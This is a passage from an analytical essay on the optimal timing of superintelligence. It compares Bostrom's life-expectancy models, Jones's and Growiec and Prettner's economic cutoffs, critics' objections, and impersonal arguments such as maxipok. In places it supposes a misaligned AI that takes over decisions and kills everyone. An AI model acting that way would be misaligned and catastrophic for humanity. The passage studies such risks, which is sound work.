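| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years |

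In the model, the less safety research achieves, the higher the maximum acceptable risk. If waiting doesn't make the launch safer, its only effect is that more people die before the launch, and the maximum returns to 97%. Long waits make sense only when the risk starts high and falls slowly but steadily.

The model also overcharges for short delays. A constant hazard of 1/40 means that about 2.5% of people die each year, which is three times as many as the 170,000 a day that Bostrom starts from. Forty years is a fair average, but most people now alive will die decades from now, not at an even rate from today. With a hazard of 1%, which allows for the population growing older during the wait, the threshold in the example drops from 9.8% to about 4% and the wait grows from 7.3 years to about 11. (The 97% figure is unaffected, because it depends only on average lifespans.)

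### Impatience, better lives and caution

Bostrom then adds three features of ordinary preferences, one after another. The table shows how each changes the result for the example of a 50% risk falling by 20% a year, and the highest risk worth taking if the only alternative is never to launch.

| Model | Highest risk worth taking, against never launching | Best wait in the example | Risk at launch |
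|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 97% | 7.3 years | 9.8% |
| Adding a 3% yearly discount | 44% | 7.8 years | 8.7% |
| Adding that life after AGI is twice as good | 72% | 5.6 years | 14% |
| Adding risk aversion | 61% | 6.5 years | 12% |

Discounting means caring less about a year of life the further off it is. At 3% a year, the 1,400 years shrink to the equivalent of about 33 years, against 18 for a normal remaining life. Success would then give people less than twice what they already have, so the highest acceptable risk falls from 97% to 44%. The best launch date barely changes, because discounting has little effect on a choice between launching in seven years and in eight.

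A better life after AGI is a reason to launch sooner, but in the example even an infinitely good life would not justify launching at a risk above 20%, because people have to survive the launch to enjoy it. Discounting the future favours a later launch unless the improvement in quality of life is large enough. It then favours an earlier launch, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

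Few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying on the spot. Bostrom accounts for this risk aversion using a typical level from health economics studies, which adds about a year to the wait.

The resulting 61% is still an enormous risk, but it is far below 97%, and the difference comes from ordinary assumptions. The economist Charles Jones, whom Bostrom cites, also found that the tolerable risk rises greatly once AI can reduce mortality.

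### Whose life expectancy?

The best launch date differs from person to person. In the example, someone with ten years left to live should want to launch after about 2.2 years, at a risk of 31%, while someone with sixty years left should prefer to wait about nine years, until the risk is below 7%. Bostrom accepts that people's interests conflict, and that an earlier launch favors the old, the sick and the poor.

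Many ethicists give extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, a view called prioritarianism. Bostrom argues that this view favours launching AGI earlier, because the badly off have less to lose and the old and sick among them may not live to see a later launch. One could object that a person who has reached about seventy has had a full life and gains little from more of it. In that case, mainly the young would stand to lose from an early launch, and the best date would be much later.

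Bostrom replies that people think this way because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which AGI would remove. He adds that old people don't seem to agree. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people value their lives, but not of how much risk they would impose on their grandchildren to live longer.

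### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

In the models so far, AGI could be launched today and safety research advances at a steady pace. Bostrom's later models split the time before launch into two phases. In the first, nobody has AGI yet, and researchers can study only weaker systems. In the second, AGI exists but its developers delay launching it. He expects rapid progress at the start of the second phase, because researchers can test the real system and use it in their research. In his scenarios, the risk falls by 70% a year for the first 3.6 months of that phase, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for five more years, and 2% a year after that.

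If AGI were ready now and carried a 20% risk, the best pause would be 1.3 years. At 50% it would be 1.3 or 4.1 years, depending on the scenario, and at 80% or more it would be 6.3 years.

Most of these pauses end exactly when Bostrom's assumed burst, or the slower period after it, ends. The advice to pause briefly therefore depends largely on his guess about when progress will slow down, for which he gives reasons but no data. The first 1.3 years also cut the risk by only about half, so in the scenario where a 50% risk calls for a 1.3-year pause, developers would launch with a 26% chance of killing everyone.

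If developers can also speed up the first phase, doing so is often the best choice in the model. In one scenario, AGI is ten years away and an immediate launch would carry a 20% risk. The best plan is then to build it at once, pause for 1.3 years and launch 8.7 years ahead of schedule. Bostrom sums up this advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". It depends on developers actually pausing once they have AGI, because a company that built it quickly and skipped the pause would take the full risk sooner.

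The same model can include safety tests. Developers start out not knowing whether the risk is 1%, 99% or one of five levels in between. They run a test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and a system with a 20% risk has a 20% chance of failing. Such tests detect very dangerous systems but barely distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one. In one scenario, testing delays the average launch from 3.9 to 5.1 years and lowers the average risk from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it brings the average launch forward from 6.3 to 4.2 years, at slightly higher risk. People do better on average in both scenarios because developers launch quickly after good results and hold back after bad ones, though Bostrom points out that developers must be willing to hold back.

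He does not present any of this as a policy. Nobody controls the date, and he lists many ways a badly run pause could make things worse.

### People care about what comes after them

Unlike a death in surgery, which usually leaves the patient's family alive, a failed launch of superintelligence would kill everyone. Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, objected on LessWrong that counting healthy years leaves out ordinary people's desire for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end. This objection applies even on a person-affecting view, since existing people have these desires.

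Bostrom replied that he would not endorse this view as the whole truth. He gives it some weight in a "moral parliament" of several ethical theories, and thinks it worth working out what each theory implies. On children, he argued in the paper that concern within families roughly cancels out, because grandparents may accept a later launch for the sake of their grandchildren, but young people may want an earlier one to save their parents. He agreed that the wish for the world not to end needs a separate analysis, which he had put off.

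The cancelling argument works for concern about relatives who are already alive, but not for the wish that humanity should continue, because no matching wish cancels it out.

Even a weak wish of this kind greatly lengthens the best wait. One reader reran the model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a 20% risk falling by 10% a year, the best wait rose from 8 months to 11 years, and people could still expect to live another 1,008 years. In the example of a 50% risk falling by 20% a year, the same sacrifice extends the wait from 7.3 to about 15 years and lowers the risk at launch from 9.8% to 1.7%. Expected lifespan changes slowly around the launch date that maximizes it, so waiting a few more years shortens it only slightly while the risk keeps falling.

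People disagree about how much the public cares whether humanity continues. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thinks almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died. He added that considering only the interests of people alive at the time would have led earlier generations to gamble everything on slim chances of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on living citizens than on preventing climate change or managing nuclear waste, and often leave their successors in debt. Another reader cited a study by Schubert and colleagues in which people did not find extinction uniquely bad when asked in the plainest way.

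These are good reasons to doubt that most people value distant generations as much as themselves. But Habryka did not claim that they do, and the rerun model rests on a much weaker assumption. Bostrom's dates follow only if people are indifferent to whether anyone comes after them, and none of this evidence suggests that they are.

The earlier *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) supports a similar conclusion. In its model, a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, while selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to accept a higher risk.

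### Nobody has asked the patient

Kulveit also complained that, in Bostrom's version of the surgery, a social planner decides when to operate, regardless of the patient's wishes. Olle Häggström gives this objection more weight in *Full speed ahead!*. Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who counts Bostrom among the main influences on his thinking about AI, was shocked that Bostrom's paper contained "not a word about consent". He wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence, though he doesn't ask for unanimity because that would amount to a ban. He expects that most people, if asked what chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000, would think the question was mad and refuse even 1%.

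That prediction is a guess, and some people would surely take a 1% risk for another 900 years. Bostrom replied to Kulveit that a patient normally makes the final decision, but someone can still work out the odds to inform it. He likewise means his calculations to be useful whoever ought to decide about AGI. He added that the real decision will probably not come from an ideal or fully legitimate process, so how people can nudge it may matter more.

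Calculating a risk doesn't take the decision away from anyone, but the surgery comparison makes the choice look more personal than it is. A heart patient can refuse an operation even if the patient in the next bed agrees to one. With AGI, a person with ten years left to live and a person with sixty get the same launch date, and at least one of them faces a risk he would have refused.

Häggström and Kulveit both criticize the paper as a "motte-and-bailey", in which an author defends a modest claim when challenged but lets people take away a much bolder one. The modest claim is that launching AGI early would extend lives under stated assumptions, and the bold one is that the world should hurry. Häggström has nightmares about policymakers reading the paper. Bostrom conceded that people might well quote it in support of the bold claim, and said he had no talent for staying on message.

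The abstract, which Marginal Revolution shared with its readers in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), gives the critics some support. Its first sentence flatly compares superintelligence to surgery, not roulette, and the person-affecting stance appears only in the second.

### Fates worse than death

All of Bostrom's models treat death as the worst outcome, with a value of zero. The LessWrong commenter cousin_it argued that AI could lead to something worse than death, because the powerful might align it to themselves and keep everyone else in servitude forever. A defender suggested that Bostrom had excluded such outcomes as "arcane", but another reader replied that fates worse than death happen every day.

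If failure meant 1,400 years of life exactly as bad as the good outcome is good, the highest risk worth taking in the simplest model would drop from 97% to 49%. If such a life were ten times as bad, the limit would be about 9%.

Bostrom considers the possibility that a misaligned superintelligence would leave people alive, but only as a reason to accept more risk. He notes that misalignment would not necessarily kill everyone, so the highest tolerable probability of misalignment could be above 97%, perhaps even 100%. This follows only if the survivors' lives would be worth living.

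### Long life without AGI

The surgery comparison also assumes there is no other treatment. The commenter quetzal_rainbow suggested cryonics, which means freezing people at death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. If it fails, the person is no worse off, and nobody else dies.

Bostrom agreed that better cryonics or, preferably, anti-ageing medicine would be a reason to launch AGI later. He thinks there is a decent chance that current cryonics methods already preserve people well enough, but almost nobody signs up. Progress against ageing has been slow, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. He also mentioned the growing danger of a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic in the meantime. If people could become safe individually and collectively, he wrote, the person-affecting view would favour "a much slower and more risk-averse pace".

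Bostrom's paper includes a version in which mortality falls to the post-AGI level as soon as AGI exists, before anyone launches it. If AGI is available now with an 80% risk, the best pause grows from 6.3 to 18 years with a discount rate of 3%, or to 34 years with a rate of 1.5%. At a 20% risk, the pause stays at 1.3 years with the 3% rate and grows to 5.1 years with the 1.5% rate. Even before a treatment arrived, Bostrom writes, it might make sense to wait 50 years to launch AGI if people became confident that a treatment was coming within five years.

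One reader complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a treatment is, although he models the speed of safety research in great detail. This seems right. In his main results, AGI is the only way to live much longer, which is a big assumption for a healthy 30-year-old who may see another fifty years of medical research.

### Killing 97% so that 3% can live

In a footnote, Bostrom says that his probability of doom can also stand for the expected share of people who die. The reader who had rerun the model with a sacrifice for future generations noticed that, on this reading, killing 97% of humanity to give the other 3% 1,400 years of life each would be worthwhile in the simplest model. The average is 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, which is more than the 40 years people would otherwise have. Almost everyone would find this deal monstrous. Yet it is arguably better than a 97% chance of extinction,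 because the survivors could have children and carry on what people value.

Bostrom answered that the model shows only that launching AGI raises life expectancy at risks of up to 97%. He said it is not meant to show that such a risk is "acceptable", and that saying so could be highly misleading. The model leaves out how the years are distributed and that extra years may matter less to someone who already has many. He added that there may be moral reasons to treat killing a random part of the population differently from letting technology advance, even if the results were the same. The killing would also leave people with very unequal lifespans, which matters to egalitarians.

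His critic replied that the problem remains at lower percentages, since the best choice in each of the later models is still to launch with some risk left, 9.8% in the example. Counted in expected years of life, launching at that risk is the same as killing about one person in ten, or some 800 million people, to give everyone else a very long life. Bostrom can reject the comparison by saying that killing is different from letting technology advance. But developers who launch a system that they know has a 9.8% chance of killing everyone are doing more than letting technology advance, and if it matters how people die, a gain in life expectancy is not enough to justify the launch.

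## How much risk do economic models allow?

Bostrom's case for taking the risk rests mainly on longer lives. The other main hope for AGI is wealth, and in *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) calculated how much extinction risk would be worth taking for it. His answers range from zero to almost 100%, and much of that spread comes from one assumption about how quickly extra money stops making people better off.

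### When to switch the AI off

In Jones's simplest model, people can run an advanced AI for as many years as they like and then switch it off. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and there is a hazard δ, a yearly probability that everyone dies. After T years consumption has risen from c0 to c0·e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive is e^(−δT). To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and nothing grows without the AI. A planner then picks the T that gives the highest expected well-being,

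e^(−δT) · u(c0·e^(gT)),

where u(c) is the well-being, or utility, that a person gets from consuming c every year. Death counts as zero.

Suppose the planner is wondering whether to run the AI for one more year. If all goes well, people's consumption will be higher by a fraction g from then on. Against that, there is a chance δ of losing their lives. Let v be the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. (Formally, v is u(c) divided by c·u′(c), where u′(c) is the utility of one more dollar.) The gain is then g and the expected loss is δ·v, so the AI should run until

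v = g/δ.

The size of the population and the discount rate drop out, because they scale the gain and the loss equally.

Jones gets v from the value of a statistical life, which is what people will pay, or accept, for small changes in their risk of dying. If 10,000 workers each take an extra one-in-10,000 chance of death for $1,000 more pay, they receive $10 million in total for one expected death. American government agencies use about that figure. Jones divides it by the 40 years a 40-year-old might have left, which gives $250,000 a year, and then by average annual consumption of about $40,000. A year of life in the United States is therefore worth roughly six years of consumption.

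In most economists' models, v rises with wealth. An extra dollar means less to a rich person than to a poor one, while another year of life means at least as much, so the rich would give up a larger multiple of their consumption to stay alive. As the AI makes people richer, v rises, and at some point further growth is no longer worth the risk.

Jones supposes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, five times the American average, with a hazard of 1%. The AI should then run until v has climbed from 6 to 10. How long that takes depends on risk aversion (γ), which measures how fast the value of extra consumption falls as people consume more. With γ = 1 (logarithmic utility), a 1% raise is worth the same to rich and poor. With γ = 2, it is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much, and with γ = 3, a quarter as much.

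In the logarithmic case, v equals 6 plus the natural logarithm of the factor by which consumption grows. For v to reach 10, consumption must grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10% annual growth this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. With γ = 2, v rises linearly with consumption and reaches 10 when people are only 57% richer.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Years of use at δ = 1% | Consumption multiplied by | Chance of extinction | Years of use at δ = 2% |
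|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% | 0 |

The last column is all zeros because, at a hazard of 2%, g/δ is 5, which is less than the 6 that a year of life is already worth. In this model, 10% growth is not worth the risk at any level of risk aversion if the hazard is above 10%/6, or about 1.7% a year.

That limit is for an average American, and poorer people would accept more risk. With γ = 2, someone who consumes half as much values a year of life at only 2.5 years of consumption and would accept a hazard of 4% a year.

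### Why infinite wealth buys so little

When γ is above 1, utility has an upper limit. With γ = 2 and today's consumption set to 1, utility is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and approaches 7 as consumption (c) goes to infinity. Unlimited wealth would add at most 1 unit of utility, while extinction would remove all 6, so nobody should accept more than a one-in-seven (14%) chance of extinction to get it.

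Even 14% overstates the acceptable risk, because people would grow richer without AI and approach the ceiling anyway. Jones's second model includes this ordinary growth, at 2% a year. It also replaces the yearly hazard with a single gamble at the start, which either kills everyone or makes everyone infinitely rich. The highest risk worth taking is then 7.1% with γ = 2 and 2.6% with γ = 3.

Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain death. Jones finds this result "unappealing" and notes that economists mostly use values of γ above 1. Most estimates from people's actual choices are also above 1, though often closer to 1.5 than to 3.

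However, there is a decent argument that the ceiling is not fixed. Nobody a thousand years ago could have bought antibiotics at any price, so the best life that money can buy has improved, and AI might keep improving it. In that case the ceiling would rise, and AI would be worth a larger risk than these figures suggest.

### Cured disease counts in the same units

The cutoffs change far more if AI also helps people live longer. Jones considers an AI that cuts everyone's yearly risk of dying from 1% to 0.5%, which in his model raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table gives the highest one-off extinction risk worth taking in each case.

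| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Extra years of life keep adding utility, whereas the utility from extra money has a ceiling. Dying of cancer and dying in human extinction are the same loss to the person who dies, so a lower risk of the first can offset a higher risk of the second. If lifespans doubled and the planner did not discount the future, a risk of up to 50% would be worth taking for the longer lives alone. Jones's planner discounts at 1% a year, which lowers the limit to 25%, and greater wealth raises it by a few percentage points. Bostrom's 97% comes from the same reasoning, with lives 35 times as long and no discounting.

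*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) shows that the risks of dying from cancer and from human extinction are interchangeable only from a selfish point of view. A selfish person discounts the future by the sum of the two risks and does not care which one kills them. Someone who cares about their family line does care, because children can replace people who die individually, but extinction leaves no one to replace the dead. If births exactly balance deaths, ordinary mortality disappears from the family's discount rate and only the extinction risk remains. Jones concedes that many people don't see a 10% chance of extinction as equivalent to losing 10% of the population, and that adopting their view could lower his cutoffs.

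Caring more about the future can raise or lower the cutoffs. When Jones lowers the discount rate, the cutoff for infinite wealth at γ = 2 drops from 7.1% to 3.1%, since there is more future to lose. If AI also halves mortality, lowering the discount rate raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%. In that calculation, births continue at the old rate while deaths fall, so the population grows faster forever. A planner who adds up everyone's well-being counts the extra people as a benefit. A reader who doesn't count them that way has no reason to accept the 91% cutoff.

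### Ordinary growth, pauses and population

In Jones's simplest model, the economy doesn't grow without AI. Tom Houlden's *‘The AI Dilemma’* (2024), an extension written for effective altruists, instead lets the economy grow at 2% a year whenever the AI is off. With γ close to 1, 10% growth from AI and a 1% hazard, the best period of use falls from 37 years to 15. With γ at 2 or 3, it falls to zero. The simplest model therefore allowed a cautious planner a few years of use only because there was no other way to get richer. The 2% growth matters much less if AI brings 30% growth.

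Houlden also added pauses to his model. There, waiting does harm by delaying wealth, whereas in Bostrom's model the harm is mostly that people die before the launch. Houlden tried a six-month pause that cuts the yearly hazard from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, with AI growth at 30%. In most cases the pause does more harm than good. It helps only when risk aversion is low and either the planner discounts the future little or safety researchers get the hazard down to 0.9%. In the best case it raises the value of the whole future by about 3%, and when it does harm, the loss is around 0.4%.

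He then let the planner choose how long to pause. If the hazard falls by 10% a year, a five-year pause cuts it to 0.6% and a thirteen-year pause to 0.27%, and each is the best choice under some settings. Oddly, his first results suggested that more risk-averse planners should never pause. In August 2025 he reported a mistake in the code, which had found only local optima, and said a corrected version finds worthwhile pauses in more cases.

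In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) questioned the assumption that an AI that doubles lifespans would not change the birth rate. If the AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the acceptable risk rises from 30% in Jones's version to 52%. If each additional person adds less value than the last, it falls to 36%, or to 8% under a more cautious formula. Nobody has measured how much a society values having more people, so the range from 8% to 52% mostly reflects a moral choice.

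harsimony also worries about repetition. Jones's cutoffs are for a single gamble, but more capable systems will follow the first. A society that accepted a 30% risk at three turning points would have only about one chance in three of surviving them all.

### What to spend on reducing the risk

If AI is coming anyway, the question is how much to spend on making it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts with a comparison to Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a disease that threatened to kill roughly 0.3% of people. Jones doesn't claim that this was the right amount. But if a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger is ten or twenty years away, spreading that sum over the intervening years gives between 5% and 10% of income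 a year, before accounting for how effectively the spending reduces the risk.

His formula for the best share of income to spend, s, is

s/(1 − s) = η × δ × V.

Here δ is the one-off extinction risk, V is the value of a person's remaining life (about 180 years of consumption), and η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. If δ is 1% and η is only 0.01, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

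In the full model's baseline, a 1% risk arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from between 0% and 2% and varying the other inputs too. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in a third of them. These results give no weight to future generations. Including one future generation the size of today's population raises the best share in the baseline from 15.8% to 29.5%.

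One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. In an interview for Stanford's business school, Jones said the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now" (Gilson 2026).

The model's weak point is η, the effectiveness of spending. A commenter on a forum post titled *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms* (orders of magnitude) asked how much risk reduction a dollar buys, and pointed out that people in the field often accuse one another of making the danger worse. Jones has no data on this, so he draws η from a wide range and assumes that spending never raises the risk. The 65% is therefore the share of his chosen range for which the best amount to spend is at least 1% of GDP, not the probability that such spending would be worthwhile. His conclusion is still fairly robust, because in the baseline the benefit of the first dollar is about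 three times its cost. But if the true risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the best amount is zero.

### A planner who would give up 87.5%

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask both of Jones's questions and sound far more alarmed. They assume that explosive growth requires AI to take over the important decisions, because human managers and politicians would slow it down. In their model, everyone dies if the AI has the wrong goals when it takes over, or if it starts with good goals but cannot correct them when circumstances change.

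In the preferred case, risk aversion is 1.5, the discount rate is 3%, and growth is 30% a year after the takeover, compared with 1.75% without it. Under these assumptions, a benevolent planner should build the AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. If the immediate risk is close to zero but the AI might turn lethal after 50 years, the planner can accept up to a 1.2% chance that it does.

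They find that a planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. They assume logarithmic utility because a more cautious planner would either refuse to build the AI or give up nearly all consumption.

However, the money comes out of an economy that grows by 30% a year. After seven years, the remaining eighth would be as large as everything people consume today. The sacrifice is large, but it is a share of a much richer future economy, so it can't be compared directly with Jones's 8% of GDP over the coming decade.

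Growiec and Prettner overstate what follows from Yann LeCun's view when they add that the planner would pay at least 10% of consumption even on his low estimates. LeCun puts the chance of doom below 0.01%. Their calculation assumes that the AI has already taken over, and uses a 1% chance that it is misaligned from the start and another 1% that it goes wrong later. In their illustration of his position, a takeover has only a 0.5% chance. So the planner is paying to avoid a risk about 200 times as large as LeCun's. With an immediate risk of 0.01%, the same formula gives roughly 0.2% of consumption a year.

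### Why the papers seem to disagree

Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because people could accept a 25% risk in exchange for doubled lifespans and still pay a great deal to reduce that risk, just as a patient who agrees to dangerous surgery will pay for a better surgeon. Jones describes his two papers as complementary.

Jones does disagree with Growiec and Prettner about whether to build AI at all. With γ = 2 and no medical benefits, Jones would accept a risk of 4.9%, while Growiec and Prettner would accept about 0.001%, although they expect growth three times as fast. Nearly all of this difference comes from the value they put on a year of life. Jones adjusts his utility function until a year of life is worth six years of consumption, to match the $10 million. Growiec and Prettner instead set utility to zero at a subsistence level, and their results imply that today's consumption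 is about 47,000 times that level. The table shows the effect of this choice in their model, with 30% growth and a 3% discount rate. The last column repeats the calculation with Jones's value of life.

| Risk aversion | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Highest risk worth taking | The same if a year of life is worth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 430 | 0.28% | 16% |
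| 2 | 47,000 | 0.001% | 7.8% |

At a risk aversion of 2, a year of an average American's life would be worth nearly $2 billion, far more than anyone pays to save a year of life. The 0.28% in the preferred case also implies too high a value, about $17 million a year.

In Jones's version, with γ = 2 and a year of life worth six years of consumption, utility is negative for anyone who consumes less than a seventh of the American average, or about $5,700 a year. With γ = 3, the threshold is around $11,000. Taken literally, these thresholds imply that billions of people would be better off dead. Logarithmic utility avoids these results, but it implies that infinite wealth is worth almost any risk. No single value of γ gives sensible answers about the poor, how much to pay for safety, and unlimited wealth, which is a good reason not to rely on any one cutoff.

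The other large difference is that Growiec and Prettner's main results leave out the longer lives individuals could gain from better medicine. They discuss AI's medical benefits as a reduction in the chance of extinction from other causes, a chance they think is tiny beside the risk from AI. But ordinary mortality kills nearly everyone within a century. Leaving it out makes sense for a planner who cares about humanity as a whole and regards each death as offset by a birth. For people who want to go on living themselves, leaving it out removes the benefit that raised Jones's limit from 4.9% to 29%.

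### Inputs that nobody has measured

Jones calls his hazard rates of 1% and 2% "completely made up", yet raising the rate from 1% to 2% cuts the optimal period of AI use from 40 years to zero. Changes in better-measured inputs can also reverse the result. His 2025 paper puts American consumption per person at $56,000 instead of $40,000, which lowers the value of a year of life from 6 years of consumption to about 4.5. With logarithmic utility and a 2% hazard, the optimal choice then changes from never using the AI to running it for more than five years and accepting a 10% chance of extinction.

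The $10 million figure is also a poor guide because it comes from small risks, and the amount people want for taking a risk doesn't rise in simple proportion to its size. A worker who accepts $1,000 for a one-in-10,000 chance of death will probably not accept $5 million for a 50% chance. To account for this, the models assume a particular shape for utility, which economists have estimated mainly from ordinary choices about work, saving and money. Growiec and Prettner admit that applying it to extinction is "uncharted territory". *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) starts from a much lower value than $10 million. It uses a figure from Richard Posner's 2004 book on catastrophes, which priced extinction at $600 trillion by counting each life at $50,000. At that value, a person would pay $500 to avoid a 1% risk of death, compared with $100,000 if a life is valued at $10 million.

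Discounting produces results that few people would defend. At a discount rate of 3% a year, with logarithmic utility and 30% growth, Growiec and Prettner's planner would agree to certain extinction 42 years after the AI takes over, when most of today's children would still be alive.

Like Bostrom, Jones treats death as the worst outcome and scores it as zero. If failure instead meant a life as bad as today's is good, his limit on the risk worth taking for infinite wealth would drop from 7.1% to 3.7%. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) makes the opposite objection, that such work simply assumes a misaligned superintelligence will harm people. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) objects more broadly that consumption, total utility and survival leave out much of what would make life after AGI good.

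All of these models also assume that a benevolent planner makes the decision, without pressure from a race between states. Growiec and Prettner expect that a few political leaders and company heads will actually decide, and that their careers suggest they are unusually willing to take risks. They argue that logarithmic utility, which they consider too reckless for humanity as a whole, may better describe how such people will choose.

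## Does the loss of future generations rule the gamble out?

Bostrom's surgery comparison leaves out everyone who has not been born yet. On an impersonal view, those people make up nearly all of what extinction would destroy. This view gives a strong reason to wait, but a much weaker reason never to build AGI, so someone who holds it could still accept the gamble.

### How much delay is a percentage point worth?

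The classic argument for waiting starts from how much is lost by waiting. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) pointed out that stars are already burning up energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support people. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, a century of delay would forgo 10²³ lives of a hundred years each, or more than ten trillion lives a second. The figure is far larger if computers can run human minds. A computer built around a star might do 10⁴² operations a second, and a brain does perhaps 10¹⁷, so each second of delay would forgo about 10²⁹ lives.

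Bostrom concluded from this argument that avoiding extinction matters more than building quickly, because a delay removes only a tiny part of a future that could last billions of years, while extinction removes all of it.

Suppose humanity has a probability P of reaching that future, which would then produce value at a steady rate for T years. A delay of d years costs P × d years of value. Raising the probability by ΔP gains ΔP × T. The two are equal when

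d = T × ΔP/P.

If the future lasts a billion years (T), the chance of survival is close to 1 (P), and a delay raises that chance by one percentage point (ΔP), then the longest delay worth accepting (d) is about 1 billion × 0.01, or 10 million years. Galaxies last longer than a billion years, so Bostrom wrote that reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of "over 10 million years". The result depends on the length of the future but not on the number of people per star, which cancels out.

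At this rate, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by one ten-millionth of a percentage point. If only present people count, the delay has to cut the risk by 0.8 percentage points, eight million times as much.

According to the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom used that phrase in his title for the loss from delaying technological development, but later writers mostly use it for the loss from extinction or a failed future.

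### From exchange rate to rule

Bostrom concluded that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, could simplify their theory to "Minimize existential risk!" He had already proposed a practical version, called maxipok, in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002). It tells people to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offered it as a rule of thumb because there are other moral aims.

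Anyone who applies maxipok to AGI should be willing to wait a very long time. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, describes even a delay of several million years as "brief". But the rule also counts against never building AGI, because a permanent ban could lead to permanent stagnation, in which people survive but never come close to the most that technology could achieve. Bostrom counts such stagnation as an existential catastrophe.

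If the only alternative to building AGI were never building it, a simple expected-value calculation would justify a very high risk of extinction. Bostrom estimates that Earth alone could support another 10¹⁶ lives, compared with 10⁵² if future minds run on computers across the reachable universe. If AGI were the only way to reach the larger number, launching it would have the higher expected value even if extinction were almost certain. The acceptable risk would therefore be higher than the 97% limit for people alive today.

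Maxipok also ignores how good the future will be if humanity survives. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) imagine a world government that would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but whose authoritarian control would make the future 5% worse forever. The expected value is 0.99 of a good future without this government and 0.95 with it, yet a follower of maxipok would choose the government. The example matters here because More and others fear that only an authoritarian regime could enforce a ban on AGI.

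A commenter on the forum post *Against Maxipok* replied that most permanent arrangements of this kind would make the future less than a tenth as good as it could have been, so they would count as existential catastrophes anyway. That may be true of a global dictatorship, but an arrangement that made the future 5% worse would not count. MacAskill and Assadi do, however, list postponing AGI among the ways to improve the future, because it would give people longer to deliberate before decisions about power and values became permanent.

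### When waiting stops helping

Damon Binder's 2021 model turns the impersonal view into a launch date. Until AGI arrives, humanity faces a background hazard λ, the yearly probability of extinction from other causes. A launch either kills everyone or lets humanity reach its full potential in safety. If the AGI risk starts at p0 and falls at a rate r, the probability that all goes well after a wait of t years is

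e^(−λt) × (1 − p0·e^(−rt)).

The first factor is the chance of surviving until the launch, and the second is the chance of surviving the launch itself. Suppose the AGI risk now stands at p. Another year of waiting lowers it by about rp. It also adds a chance λ of dying out beforehand, which makes a difference only if the launch would have succeeded. Waiting therefore helps as long as rp is greater than λ(1 − p), and the best time to launch is when

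p = λ/(λ + r).

For example, if the AGI risk starts at 50% and falls by 20% a year, and the background risk is 0.1% a year, the threshold is 0.001/0.224, or just under 0.5%. The AGI risk takes about 21 years to fall that far. Launching then gives humanity a 97.5% chance of survival, compared with 90% if it launches after 7.3 years, the best date for existing people under the same assumptions.

The next table varies the assumptions, again purely as an illustration, with an initial risk of 50% throughout.

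| Background risk each year | AGI risk falls each year by | Best wait | AGI risk at launch | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 20% | 31 years | 0.04% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 20% | 21 years | 0.45% | 97.5% |
| 1% | 20% | 11 years | 4.3% | 86% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 170 years | 9% | 77% |
| 1% | 1% | 3 months | 50% | 50% |

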